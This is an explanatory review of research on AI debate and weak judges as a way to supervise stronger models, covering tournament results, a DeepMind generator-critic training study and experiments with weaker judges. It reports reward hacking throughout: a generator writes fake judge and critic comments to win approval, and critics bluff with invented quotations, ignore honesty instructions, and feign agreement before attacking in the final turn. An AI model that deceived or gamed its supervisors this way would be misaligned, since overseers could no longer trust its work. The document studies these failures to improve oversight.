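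Both sides became more persuasive together in these debates, so the results are not evidence that persuasive models are good for the truth in general. In consultancy, where nobody argues back, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. Drafting many arguments and keeping the best helped consultants more when defending the wrong answer than the right one.

### An illustration of what a skill gap can do

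Khan and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy only in debates between copies of the same model, but the formula can also predict what happens when one debater is stronger. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose any debater's rating is 150 points higher when it defends the correct answer.

| Honest debater compared with opponent | Judge is right |
|---|---|
| 300 points stronger | 93% |
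| Equally strong | 70% |
| 150 points weaker | 50% |
| 300 points weaker | 30% |

An honest debater who is 150 points weaker than its opponent loses the advantage of being right, and the judge is no more accurate than chance. If the honest debater is 300 points weaker, the judge is wrong more often than right.

If chance decides which of two debaters 300 points apart defends the truth, the judge is right 61% of the time, compared with 70% when the debaters are equal. Because 70% leaves less room to rise than to fall, a stronger honest debater raises the judge's accuracy by only 23 percentage points, while a weaker one lowers it by 41.

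A gap of 300 points is realistic. In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 32 drafts won 82% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo with the best of eight. The stronger debater in the illustration also wins 82% of the time on average, with 93% when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. If being right was worth about 150 points in those tournament debates, the judge would have accepted the correct answer only about 30% of the time when GPT-3.5-Turbo defended it.

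Using less capable judges reduced the gap but did not solve the problem. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate in the same debates fell from 82% to 75% when Claude 2.1 judged and to 70% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. These judges were worse at recognizing a skilful argument, but they were also worse at recognizing the correct answer in debates between equal opponents.

### Running the debate again with the sides swapped

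A supervisor who suspects a skill gap could hold each debate twice, swap the debaters' sides in between and accept the verdict only if the judge picks the same answer both times. Here is what would happen in a hundred questions with the 300-point gap from the illustration, if errors in the two debates are independent:

- The judge picks the correct answer both times in 28.
- The judge picks the wrong answer both times in 5.
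- The judge contradicts the first verdict in 67, nearly always because the stronger debater won both debates.

The supervisor keeps a third of the verdicts, and about 85% of those are right. The skill gap has no effect on this 85%. It improves the odds of a correct verdict in one debate by exactly as much as it worsens them in the other, so the odds that two matching verdicts are right depend only on the value of being right:

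10^((150 + 300)/400) × 10^((150 − 300)/400) = 10^(300/400) ≈ 5.6 to 1

If the debaters were equally strong, matching verdicts would also be right 85% of the time, but the supervisor could keep 58 of the hundred instead of 33.

Swapping sides shows a supervisor which verdicts to distrust, but it does not improve accuracy if the supervisor has to answer every question. Guessing on the 67 unsettled questions would bring the total to 61 right out of a hundred, the same as after a single debate.

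In practice, matching verdicts would probably be right less than 85% of the time, because both debates are about the same question. If the story never states the correct answer, either debater will struggle to prove it. Swapping sides also corrects only for a difference in skill between the debaters. It doesn't help if every model argues better for the wrong answer, perhaps because they all believe it, or if the debaters are copies of one model. Khan and colleagues swapped sides to rate the debaters fairly, and did not test swapping as a way to filter verdicts.

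Model judges tended to favour an answer because of its position on the page. To correct for this bias, each judge read every transcript twice, with answers A and B swapped the second time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict after the swap and was more than 98% confident both times.

### When the honest debater picks the wrong quote

Human judges gave 953 verdicts on debates and consultancies about 47 questions. They were wrong in 12% of the debates and 22% of the consultancies. Khan and colleagues read all 161 errors and found that the most common problem in debates was that the honest debater argued weakly. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, and in 26% it had not properly answered its opponent. In 25%, the judge had misread something or overlooked evidence.

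The honest debater often failed to quote a line in the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Sometimes it repeated a quote from an earlier round instead. The student debaters in New York had made the same kind of mistake. Khan and colleagues, like the New York study, examined only debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, so a difference in general ability can't explain these failures. The honest debater may have had the harder task, because it sometimes needs one particular line from a long story, while its opponent can use any line that sounds right out of context.

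One possible remedy is to hold the debate several times. Khan and colleagues gave each human judge of a question a newly generated debate, so the honest debater had a new chance to find the right quote each time. When they combined up to six verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They did not determine whether this corrected mistakes by the judges or by the honest debaters. Taking the majority of several verdicts by GPT-4-Turbo added only about 4 points. The smaller gain may mean that new debates help more than extra verdicts alone, but it may also be that a model repeats its own mistakes when it judges repeatedly.

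Weighted voting was also the best method for human judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, where it raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Neither voting nor discussion significantly improved the accuracy of groups of model judges.

### Asking questions, checking quotes and declining to decide

If honest debaters leave out the decisive line, the judge could try asking for it. Khan and colleagues tested this by letting some human judges question the debaters after each of the first two rounds, while others read a finished transcript. The two groups were equally accurate. Letting a model judge ask questions did not help either, and may have made its verdicts slightly less accurate.

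This surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to direct the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about. But the judge doesn't know which line to ask for, and a debater who has overlooked it may overlook it again. Each group of human judges gave about 240 verdicts on debates, so the experiment could have missed an effect of around 6 points from questions. The debates were also fixed at three rounds, which may have prevented some of the confusion that questions had cleared up in New York.

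This result is less informative about questions in court. A judge who asks the café owner what the joiner said about payment draws on experience of how debts usually end. The judges in this experiment had no comparable experience with the plot of an unfamiliar story.

Longer debates did not make model judges more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same in debates of up to six rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell noticeably after the second round. Michael and colleagues proposed making judges wait for another round before deciding, but this rule may suit people better than weak models.

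Verified quotes made a bigger difference. GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate when it judged debates without quotes, because debaters could invent a story that suited their answer. It was most accurate when debaters could show only quotes, with no arguments of their own. This suggests that restricting what debaters may say can limit the effect of rhetorical skill, although a debater still needs skill to find the right quote. The judge also has to pay attention to the verification. With their original instructions, model judges trusted invented quotes as much as genuine ones, and Khan and colleagues had to tell them more explicitly not to.

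Judges can also decline to decide when they are unsure. Human judges were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so about 77% of the less confident verdicts must have been right too. Ignoring them therefore makes sense only if an error is much worse than an unanswered question.

It also depends on judges knowing when they are unsure. People who judged debates tended to be underconfident, but model judges were overconfident, so ignoring the models' less confident verdicts helped less. Even for people, the 94% comes from debates between equal opponents. A dishonest debater who is much better than the honest one may make the judge confident in a wrong answer, and ignoring less confident verdicts would not remove that error.

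### Training models to win

Khan and colleagues strengthened their debaters by selecting among drafts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on debates against copies of itself. They rewarded it for arguments that convinced the judge, regardless of which answer was correct.

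As the model became better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Training a consultant to convince the same judge brought no such improvement. Like Khan and colleagues, the researchers measured the model's skill through matches between its different versions, with each question argued from both sides. But they measured accuracy only in debates between identical copies, so the gain shows what happens when both sides improve together.

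Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much rebuttal contributes. In their "double consultancy" setup, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither advocate has seen the other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. An honest debater who presents a decent case but ignores the opponent may therefore give the judge most of the benefit of a debate.

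That conclusion may not hold for better debaters, because this model was not very good at rebuttal, and leaving out weak rebuttals makes little difference. In one published debate, about why a family in a story is travelling, each debater began its reply by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, but neither gave much support for the accusation.

### Stronger and weaker advisers

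Other researchers have reported results separately for each side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) measures how a critic changes the judge's trust in right answers and in wrong ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies contests between a "Houdini", which tries to defeat supervision, and a "Guard", which tries to prevent this. The researchers had every model play both roles against every other model, and rated it separately in each role with the formula Khan and colleagues used. They describe a model's rating in a role as rising with its general ability only within a certain range and staying flat above and below it. A gap in general ability may therefore have a large effect in one contest and almost none in another.

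Rahman, Issaka and colleagues compared stronger and weaker consultants more directly in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 and the climate were true. When GPT-4o was the judge, a stronger consultant helped it more than a weaker one did. Both swayed Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, about equally. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced both judges' accuracy.

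Debate made both judges' accuracy more stable, although accuracy still depended somewhat on how strong the debaters were. GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on whether the honest debater spoke first. The added stability suggests that any opponent limits the damage a persuasive liar can do, but it doesn't establish how weak the honest debater can be and still have this effect.

The same study included human judges, who assessed only the COVID-19 claims and heard equally strong advisers. They were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. The difference was especially large for people who had started with the right answer. About half of them changed their minds when a consultant argued against them, but only 12% to 20% did, depending on their initial confidence, when another debater defended the right answer.

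A debate's format can create an inequality even if the debaters are identical. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the debater who spoke second in each round had a significant advantage. It could attack what the first speaker had just said, and nobody could answer its last argument. Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. avoided this advantage by having both sides write at the same time.

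In that study, the researchers also asked four models about 300 moral and political questions, repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 on which the models' views were consistent. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, but in direct comparisons GPT-5 rated their arguments against it as better, especially in clarity and relevance. A supervisor who grades the quality of the arguments may therefore misjudge which debater has the advantage.

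Letting debaters choose their side is not enough either. The models in this study could choose, and they knew what kind of person the judge was supposed to be. They tended to pick the position that would appeal to that person, even when they held the opposite view. Two debaters who are free to give the same answer may therefore agree on whatever the judge already believes.

### Stronger plaintiffs and stronger defendants in a simulated court

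*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test of unequal advocacy by simulating Chinese civil trials. Language models played the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge, using the complaints, defences and evidence from real cases. The judge could question both parties and look up laws before writing a judgment. Another copy of the judge's model then scored how closely the judgment matched the real court's, mainly on who won, who was liable and for how much.

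In one experiment with 30 cases, Chen and colleagues gave one party instructions that made it a stronger advocate and left the other unchanged:

| Simulated trial | Overall score | Score for deciding who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parties | 5.47 | 6.17 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 | 6.63 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 | 5.50 |

The judgments were closer to the real ones with a stronger plaintiff and further from them with a stronger defendant. Chen and colleagues point out that the plaintiff has to set out the claims, the people responsible and the remedies, so a clearer plaintiff gives the judge a better structure for the judgment. They also cite research suggesting that the amount a plaintiff demands can influence the amount a court awards. They don't take the result to mean that plaintiffs are usually right.

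A simpler explanation may be that the real courts mostly ruled for the plaintiffs, so a stronger plaintiff was usually arguing for the answer that the scoring treats as correct. In that case the experiment shows the same pattern as the Elo formula, in which an advocate's skill improves accuracy when they argue for the right side and reduces it when they argue for the wrong one. The real judgments may also reflect differences in the lawyers' skill, so a better score does not necessarily mean a fairer result.

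The differences are also fairly small for an experiment with 30 cases and no reported margins of error. Changing only the order in which the parties presented the evidence lowered the score to 5.09, a drop about two-thirds as large as the one caused by a stronger defendant. Separately scoring the cases that real defendants won would help to decide between the two explanations. If a stronger defendant improved the judgments in those cases, the benefit came from the stronger party being on the right side. If a stronger plaintiff still improved them, the benefit probably came from the clearer structure.

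## Google DeepMind's training of a generator against a critic

In the tournament and the simulated court, one advocate was stronger because researchers had given it a better model, more drafts or better instructions. Having copies of one model argue both sides is supposed to prevent this. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single model with one copy solving mathematics problems and the other criticizing the solutions. The contest still became lopsided, because the critic had the easier job.

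### One model in two roles

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. If another model gives the scores, the first can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether an opponent would reduce it.

In each debate, the generator wrote a solution that ended in a final answer, and the critic argued against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the final answer was correct. It judged each debate eight times, and the two debaters split the reward according to the verdicts. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both debaters were the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was trained in both roles. The judge was not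 trained during the experiment.

The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure the results. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the experiment imitates a situation in which an AI system has become more capable than its supervisor.

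A developer using this method would keep only the generator's first solution from the debate, so Kenton and colleagues don't object to a critic that lies, as long as the generator learns to answer correctly. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, although a prosecutor seems closer, since the critic attacks every solution, right or wrong.

### What happened without a critic

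Kenton and colleagues compared the debate with two simpler kinds of training:

| What determined the generator's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a criticism | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the estimate treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

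The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic.

The judge also stayed reliable for longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

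(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, and *TN* is the number of wrong answers it rejected. *FP* is the number of wrong answers it accepted, and *FN* is the number of correct answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because if 75% of the answers are correct, a judge can be right 75% of the time by accepting everything.

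Part of the delay in reward hacking could come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debates, and only half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. But slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak, and the solutions also looked different.

When trained without a critic, the generator learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

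In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the typing left to do after lunch. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others, so the correct answer is 704. The generator also wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name, although this run had no critic. The judge repeated the generator's argument and accepted the answer. An opponent could have exposed the mistake with one sentence about letter 9.

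The ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses whatever the problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

The researchers also tried two ways of helping the judge without an opponent. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one sped up reward hacking. Asking the generator to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the decline afterwards was steeper.

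### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early experiments, the critic could write criticisms of any length. They grew much longer, the judge tended to accept long criticisms, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers think the critic has an advantage because it moves second. It can adapt its criticism to the solution, while the generator has to write one that will withstand whatever attack the critic chooses. The judge's instructions may have made this worse. The generator was supposed to win if its final answer was correct, even if its reasoning had a gap. But if the critic points out a real gap, even one that doesn't affect the answer, the judge can no longer rely on the solution and has to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than confirming that the gap exists.

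Google DeepMind's remedy was to limit criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduce the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning and the generator's solution had no word limit. All three limits kept the contest balanced enough for training to work, and peak accuracy was similar across them. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy remained stable.

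Short criticisms could still be good ones. In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It calculated a lower limit for a quantity in the problem and assumed the quantity could reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that it could not. At that limit, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one. The judge checked this and correctly ruled against the generator. In another debate, the critic accused a correct solution of contradicting itself about a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the accusation.

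Both errors were easy to state briefly, but many are not. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a word limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake clearly enough for the judge to understand. A limit short enough to keep a bad critic from overwhelming the judge may therefore be too short for a good critic to explain a real error. This would matter more for a long legal or scientific argument than for a competition problem with a single numerical answer.

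Instructing the critic to be fair had very little effect. One set of instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions and avoid misleading the judge. Another required it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under both sets of instructions. Training rewarded it more for winning than for following the instruction to be honest. Lawyers would face the same pressure under Frankel's proposed duty to report unhelpful evidence, and the duty would depend on courts punishing those who ignored it.

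### A right of reply before a weaker judge

The judge in the main experiment could often check the mathematics itself. To test a judge that had to rely more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words.

The critic then relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and emphasized these claims in capital letters. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts were much less reliable than the ordinary judge's, though still better than when it had no critic.

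Letting the generator reply recovered much of the loss. The generator's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy in two-turn debates with the ordinary judge, and the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics. The weakened judge's reliability still declined during training, at about the same rate as the ordinary judge's but from a lower starting point. Early tests with the ordinary judge found no benefit from a reply, probably because that judge could already detect most of the bluffs.

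A reply should be especially useful against an invented quotation, since the generator wrote the solution that the critic claims to quote. But the replies had faults too, as the generator also used capital letters and accused the critic of bad faith. Because the judge already has the full solution, software that checks quotations, like the kind in the debates about hidden stories, could catch an invented quotation without another turn. It would still miss a false claim about what the problem means.

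In one published example, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a calculation but named no error. The generator replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the generator's correct answer. Kenton and colleagues call the criticism a vague bluff, but one version of the critic's instructions told it to do this when it couldn't find a mistake. A judge might reasonably take such a criticism as weak evidence that the solution is sound.

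The value of a reply also depends on who speaks last. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with smaller models, and in one version the critic had a final turn after the generator's reply. The critic learned to say first that the solution appeared correct, then condemn it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think the difference from their own results has to do with the problems Wells and colleagues used, which were easy enough that the untrained model could already solve most of them. Wells and colleagues had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. That may be part of the explanation, but the critic in the DeepMind experiment also learned to exploit the judge until the researchers limited how much it could write. Carro and colleagues describe preventing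 such exploitation as an open challenge.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

Kenton and colleagues tested frozen models as outside critics, an approach a developer might use to avoid these problems because such critics don't learn to win. The results were similar to having no critic or worse. The researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator.

Gould and colleagues, at the research group Arcadia Alignment, found almost the opposite in 2026, though they didn't train any models. They used 28 problems involving programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each one, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of every solution and, in some versions, 20 replies to every criticism. A weaker judge then estimated the chance that each solution was correct. The researchers could make the generator stronger by selecting solutions that did well, and the critic stronger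 by selecting criticisms that did the most damage. If *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's estimate for solution *a* after criticism *c*, then with unlimited selection the generator would look for the solution that achieves

max over *a* of (min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*))

In other words, it would choose the solution that holds up best against the worst criticism.

Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but strengthening the critic made almost no further difference. A reply helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's estimates over several ordinary criticisms helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one mostly added little. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that several separate debates about a question work better than one.

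The two results conflict less than they seem to. Arcadia Alignment selected solutions separately for each problem, so the generator had no chance to learn a trick that would fool the same critic on every problem. The DeepMind generator could learn such tricks throughout training, and a frozen critic could not adapt to them. An untrained critic may therefore be good enough until the generator learns to fool it. But the tests with frozen critics were preliminary, and the Arcadia study was too small to detect modest benefits from a stronger critic.

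Strengthening the critic did help with some programming problems where it could only just find a counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong result. One such problem concerned a random walk. In its simplest interesting case, a walker starts at the middle of three points in a row and keeps moving to a neighbouring point at random until it has visited both ends. The generator guessed a formula that gives an average of six steps. In a weaker criticism, the critic also calculated six and concluded that the formula happened to be right in this case. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger criticism, the critic calculated four and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

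Arcadia Alignment counts the second criticism as a successful counterexample, but the true average is five steps. The walker needs one step to reach the first end. After that, each two-step trip back through the middle has a 50% chance of reaching the other end, which adds four steps on average. The critic was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong value, and the judge didn't notice the error. An equally confident critic with equally bad arithmetic could have convinced the judge to reject a correct formula.

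### Knowing the truth and persuading the judge of it

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic was unable to recognize wrong answers or unable to convince the judge that they were wrong. They froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

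The model could therefore learn to recognize many mistakes, but learning to convince the judge of them was harder. The researchers suggest that the judge's initial judgment may have been too hard to change, or that its responses may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn what worked. They also caution that the rewards in the two versions are not directly comparable, so the experiment doesn't measure the size of the difference.

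A café owner who has the email could have a similar problem if she couldn't explain to the judge why it settled the debt. More evidence would not help her. A debater in this position needs either a judge who asks what follows from the evidence or more room to explain it than the word limit allows.

### What equal skill means when the roles differ

The generator and critic were the same model, and in that sense had identical abilities. Swapping sides would have revealed nothing, because each copy would have gained the advantages of the other's role.

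Equal win rates are not the right goal either. If 75% of the solutions are correct and the judge makes no mistakes, the generator should win 75% of the debates. It should win more often as it improves. What matters is how much better correct solutions do than wrong ones, as in these hypothetical cases where 75% of the solutions are correct:

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Generator wins |
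|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 96% | 84% | 93% |
| Well matched | 88% | 24% | 72% |
| Too strong | 12% | 4% | 10% |

When the critic is too weak or too strong, the verdict depends mostly on the role and only slightly on the truth. The judge accepts wrong answers if the critic is too weak and rejects good ones if it is too strong.

The last row also shows how a generator can improve while the judge gets worse, as happened in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. A correct solution is still three times as likely to win as a wrong one, which can be enough to favour correct solutions if training compares several attempts at the same problem. Arcadia Alignment similarly argues that a judge's signal only has to be informative on average for the generator to improve. In another example, DeepMind's researchers instructed the critic to mislead the judge. The judge's verdicts became less reliable,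 but the generator's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic.

This is an advantage of using debate for training, but it doesn't help someone who needs the verdict itself. In a court that accepted only 12% of good claims, 88% of the people with good claims would lose, even though having a good claim improved their chances. A supervisor who uses a debate to decide whether to trust one particular answer has the same problem.

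Without an answer key, it's also hard to tell whether the contest is balanced. A critic that wins almost every debate is an obvious warning of imbalance, but a generator that wins 72% of the time could be facing a good critic or a mediocre one. For questions without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest checking the results with a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training.

That judge may have some of the same weaknesses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models, without a critic, to give answers to school mathematics problems that the models themselves would approve. The rate at which they approved their own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% of the answers were correct. A separate judge, more than three times the size of the model, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before the training and 77% afterwards, so the new mistakes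 also fooled a judge that was not used in the training.

Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess worked much better, reducing the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. But Zhou's judge could solve most of the problems on its own. DeepMind's judge could solve only two-thirds of its problems, and would probably have rejected many correct solutions if it had accepted only answers that matched its own. The safeguard is therefore least useful when the generator knows much more than the judge, which is the situation debate is meant for.

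## Weaker judges that check a critic's claims or merely repeat them

Making a judge solve each problem before it assesses an answer works only if the judge is good at the problems. A weaker judge may still be able to check a single claim. If the café owner tells the court that the joiner agreed to accept $5,000, the judge can ask to see the email or just record her claim. Similarly, some AI judges check a critic's claims and others merely repeat them. In experiments from 2026, the critic helped only the judges that checked.

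### Five pairs of debaters and judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal paired strong debaters with weaker judges from the same developer. One copy of the debater, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution, and the two exchanged arguments. The judge saw the whole problem and the solution, so the debaters didn't have to quote from a text the judge couldn't see.

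The critic was free to agree, so it was more like a second opinion than an opposing lawyer. The baseline was also milder than the usual consultancy, because the consultant defended an answer it had chosen instead of one the researchers had assigned.

The debates covered 976 programming problems, where hidden tests show whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The proposers solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, so a judge could seem fairly accurate by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, the average of two scores:

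F1 for correct answers = 2*TP* ÷ (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

F1 for wrong answers = 2*TN* ÷ (2*TN* + *FP* + *FN*)

The letters have the same meaning as in the Matthews coefficient, so *FP* is the number of wrong answers the judge accepted. If 60.8% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because its F1 is 0.76 for the correct answers and 0 for the wrong ones.

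| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
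| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

The larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the three successful pairs gained between 7 and 16 points. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. The Gemini judge accepted a wrong answer in 18% of consultancies and 8% of debates, and it hardly ever rejected a correct one in either. Extra text doesn't explain the gain, at least on code, because adding a second consultant did not bring consultancy level with debate for the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

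When the researchers posted a summary, *When does debate help a weak judge*, Julian Michael, who had led the human debates at New York University, raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 rewards a judge for balancing its verdicts. If half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one that accepts 90% at random has 0.40, though neither is better than chance. The researchers replied with figures for ordinary accuracy, which seem to settle this objection. Debate raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairs and by about one point in the other two.

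Michael's other objection was that a critic with no reason to mislead anyone is part of a grading system rather than an opponent. The researchers agreed that their debates were not adversarial. Their results therefore show how a weak judge uses an honest but fallible critic, but not how it would handle one that lies skillfully.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held. First, the critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that was not enough. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying solutions than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points, so neither had much to add.

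Second, the judge had to verify the critic's claims rather than just summarize them. To measure this, the researchers had a Claude Opus model read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judges checked less when there was a critic. When the critic gave only an opening statement, the share of verdicts with any checking fell to 16% for gpt-oss and 25% for the smaller Qwen judge. No person confirmed the Claude model's labels, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 82% to 31%.

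In one problem, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram, with a given number of nodes. Counting the nodes in each node's branch (the node itself and everything below it) and adding up the counts had to produce a given total. With three nodes, the total can't be less than 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. But the proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than the number of nodes, so it would accept three nodes with a total of 4. Without a critic, the larger pair's Qwen judge went through the sample inputs, added one trivial case and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a new test, found that the program failed it and changed its verdict.

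The gpt-oss judge did much worse on a program that should have printed 1 for input 0 but printed 4. The critic named this case, although it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge drew up a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for zero. The program was a few lines long and contained no such rule, but the judge dismissed the critic's claim with 99% confidence.

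It's less clear how much the successful judges checked the critic's claims. Their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, as we would expect if they mostly adopted its opinion. *When does debate help a weak judge* (June 2026 version) says that much of the benefit probably came from the critic's ability and that the judges were likely "just rubber stamping". For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong.

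That conclusion may be a little too harsh. A judge that copied every opinion would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. The questions a good critic gets wrong are also harder for the judge, and a judge can actually check the code and still notice only what the critic told it to look for. But if the judge's verdicts are hardly better than the critic's, a supervisor might as well ask the critic, provided there is reason to trust it.

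Telling a judge to verify claims did not reliably make it do so. The original instructions required the judge to work through an example and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, but the gpt-oss judge mostly skipped this in debates. The larger pair's Qwen judge sometimes took the instruction too far. In one debate it claimed that a correct program would overwrite the last item in a list, though the line just above ruled that out, and it overruled a proposer and critic who were both right. When the researchers deleted these instructions, this judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy and barely changed in debates. The gpt-oss judge got worse without them, partly because the software had more trouble reading its verdicts.

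Rebuttals made no measurable difference to verdicts. In the successful pairs, a judge that read only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as one that read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A reply did help a weakened judge when Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, but their critic had learned to bluff. An untrained critic may just agree with the proposer, which leaves the proposer less to rebut.

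Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether one of them would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable. When the researchers added mathematics problems, the gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code, improved by 5 points in accuracy over consultancy. But its judge had a macro-F1 of 0.75 both after a debate and after reading the solution alone, so the debate seems only to have avoided the harm done by a persuasive consultant.

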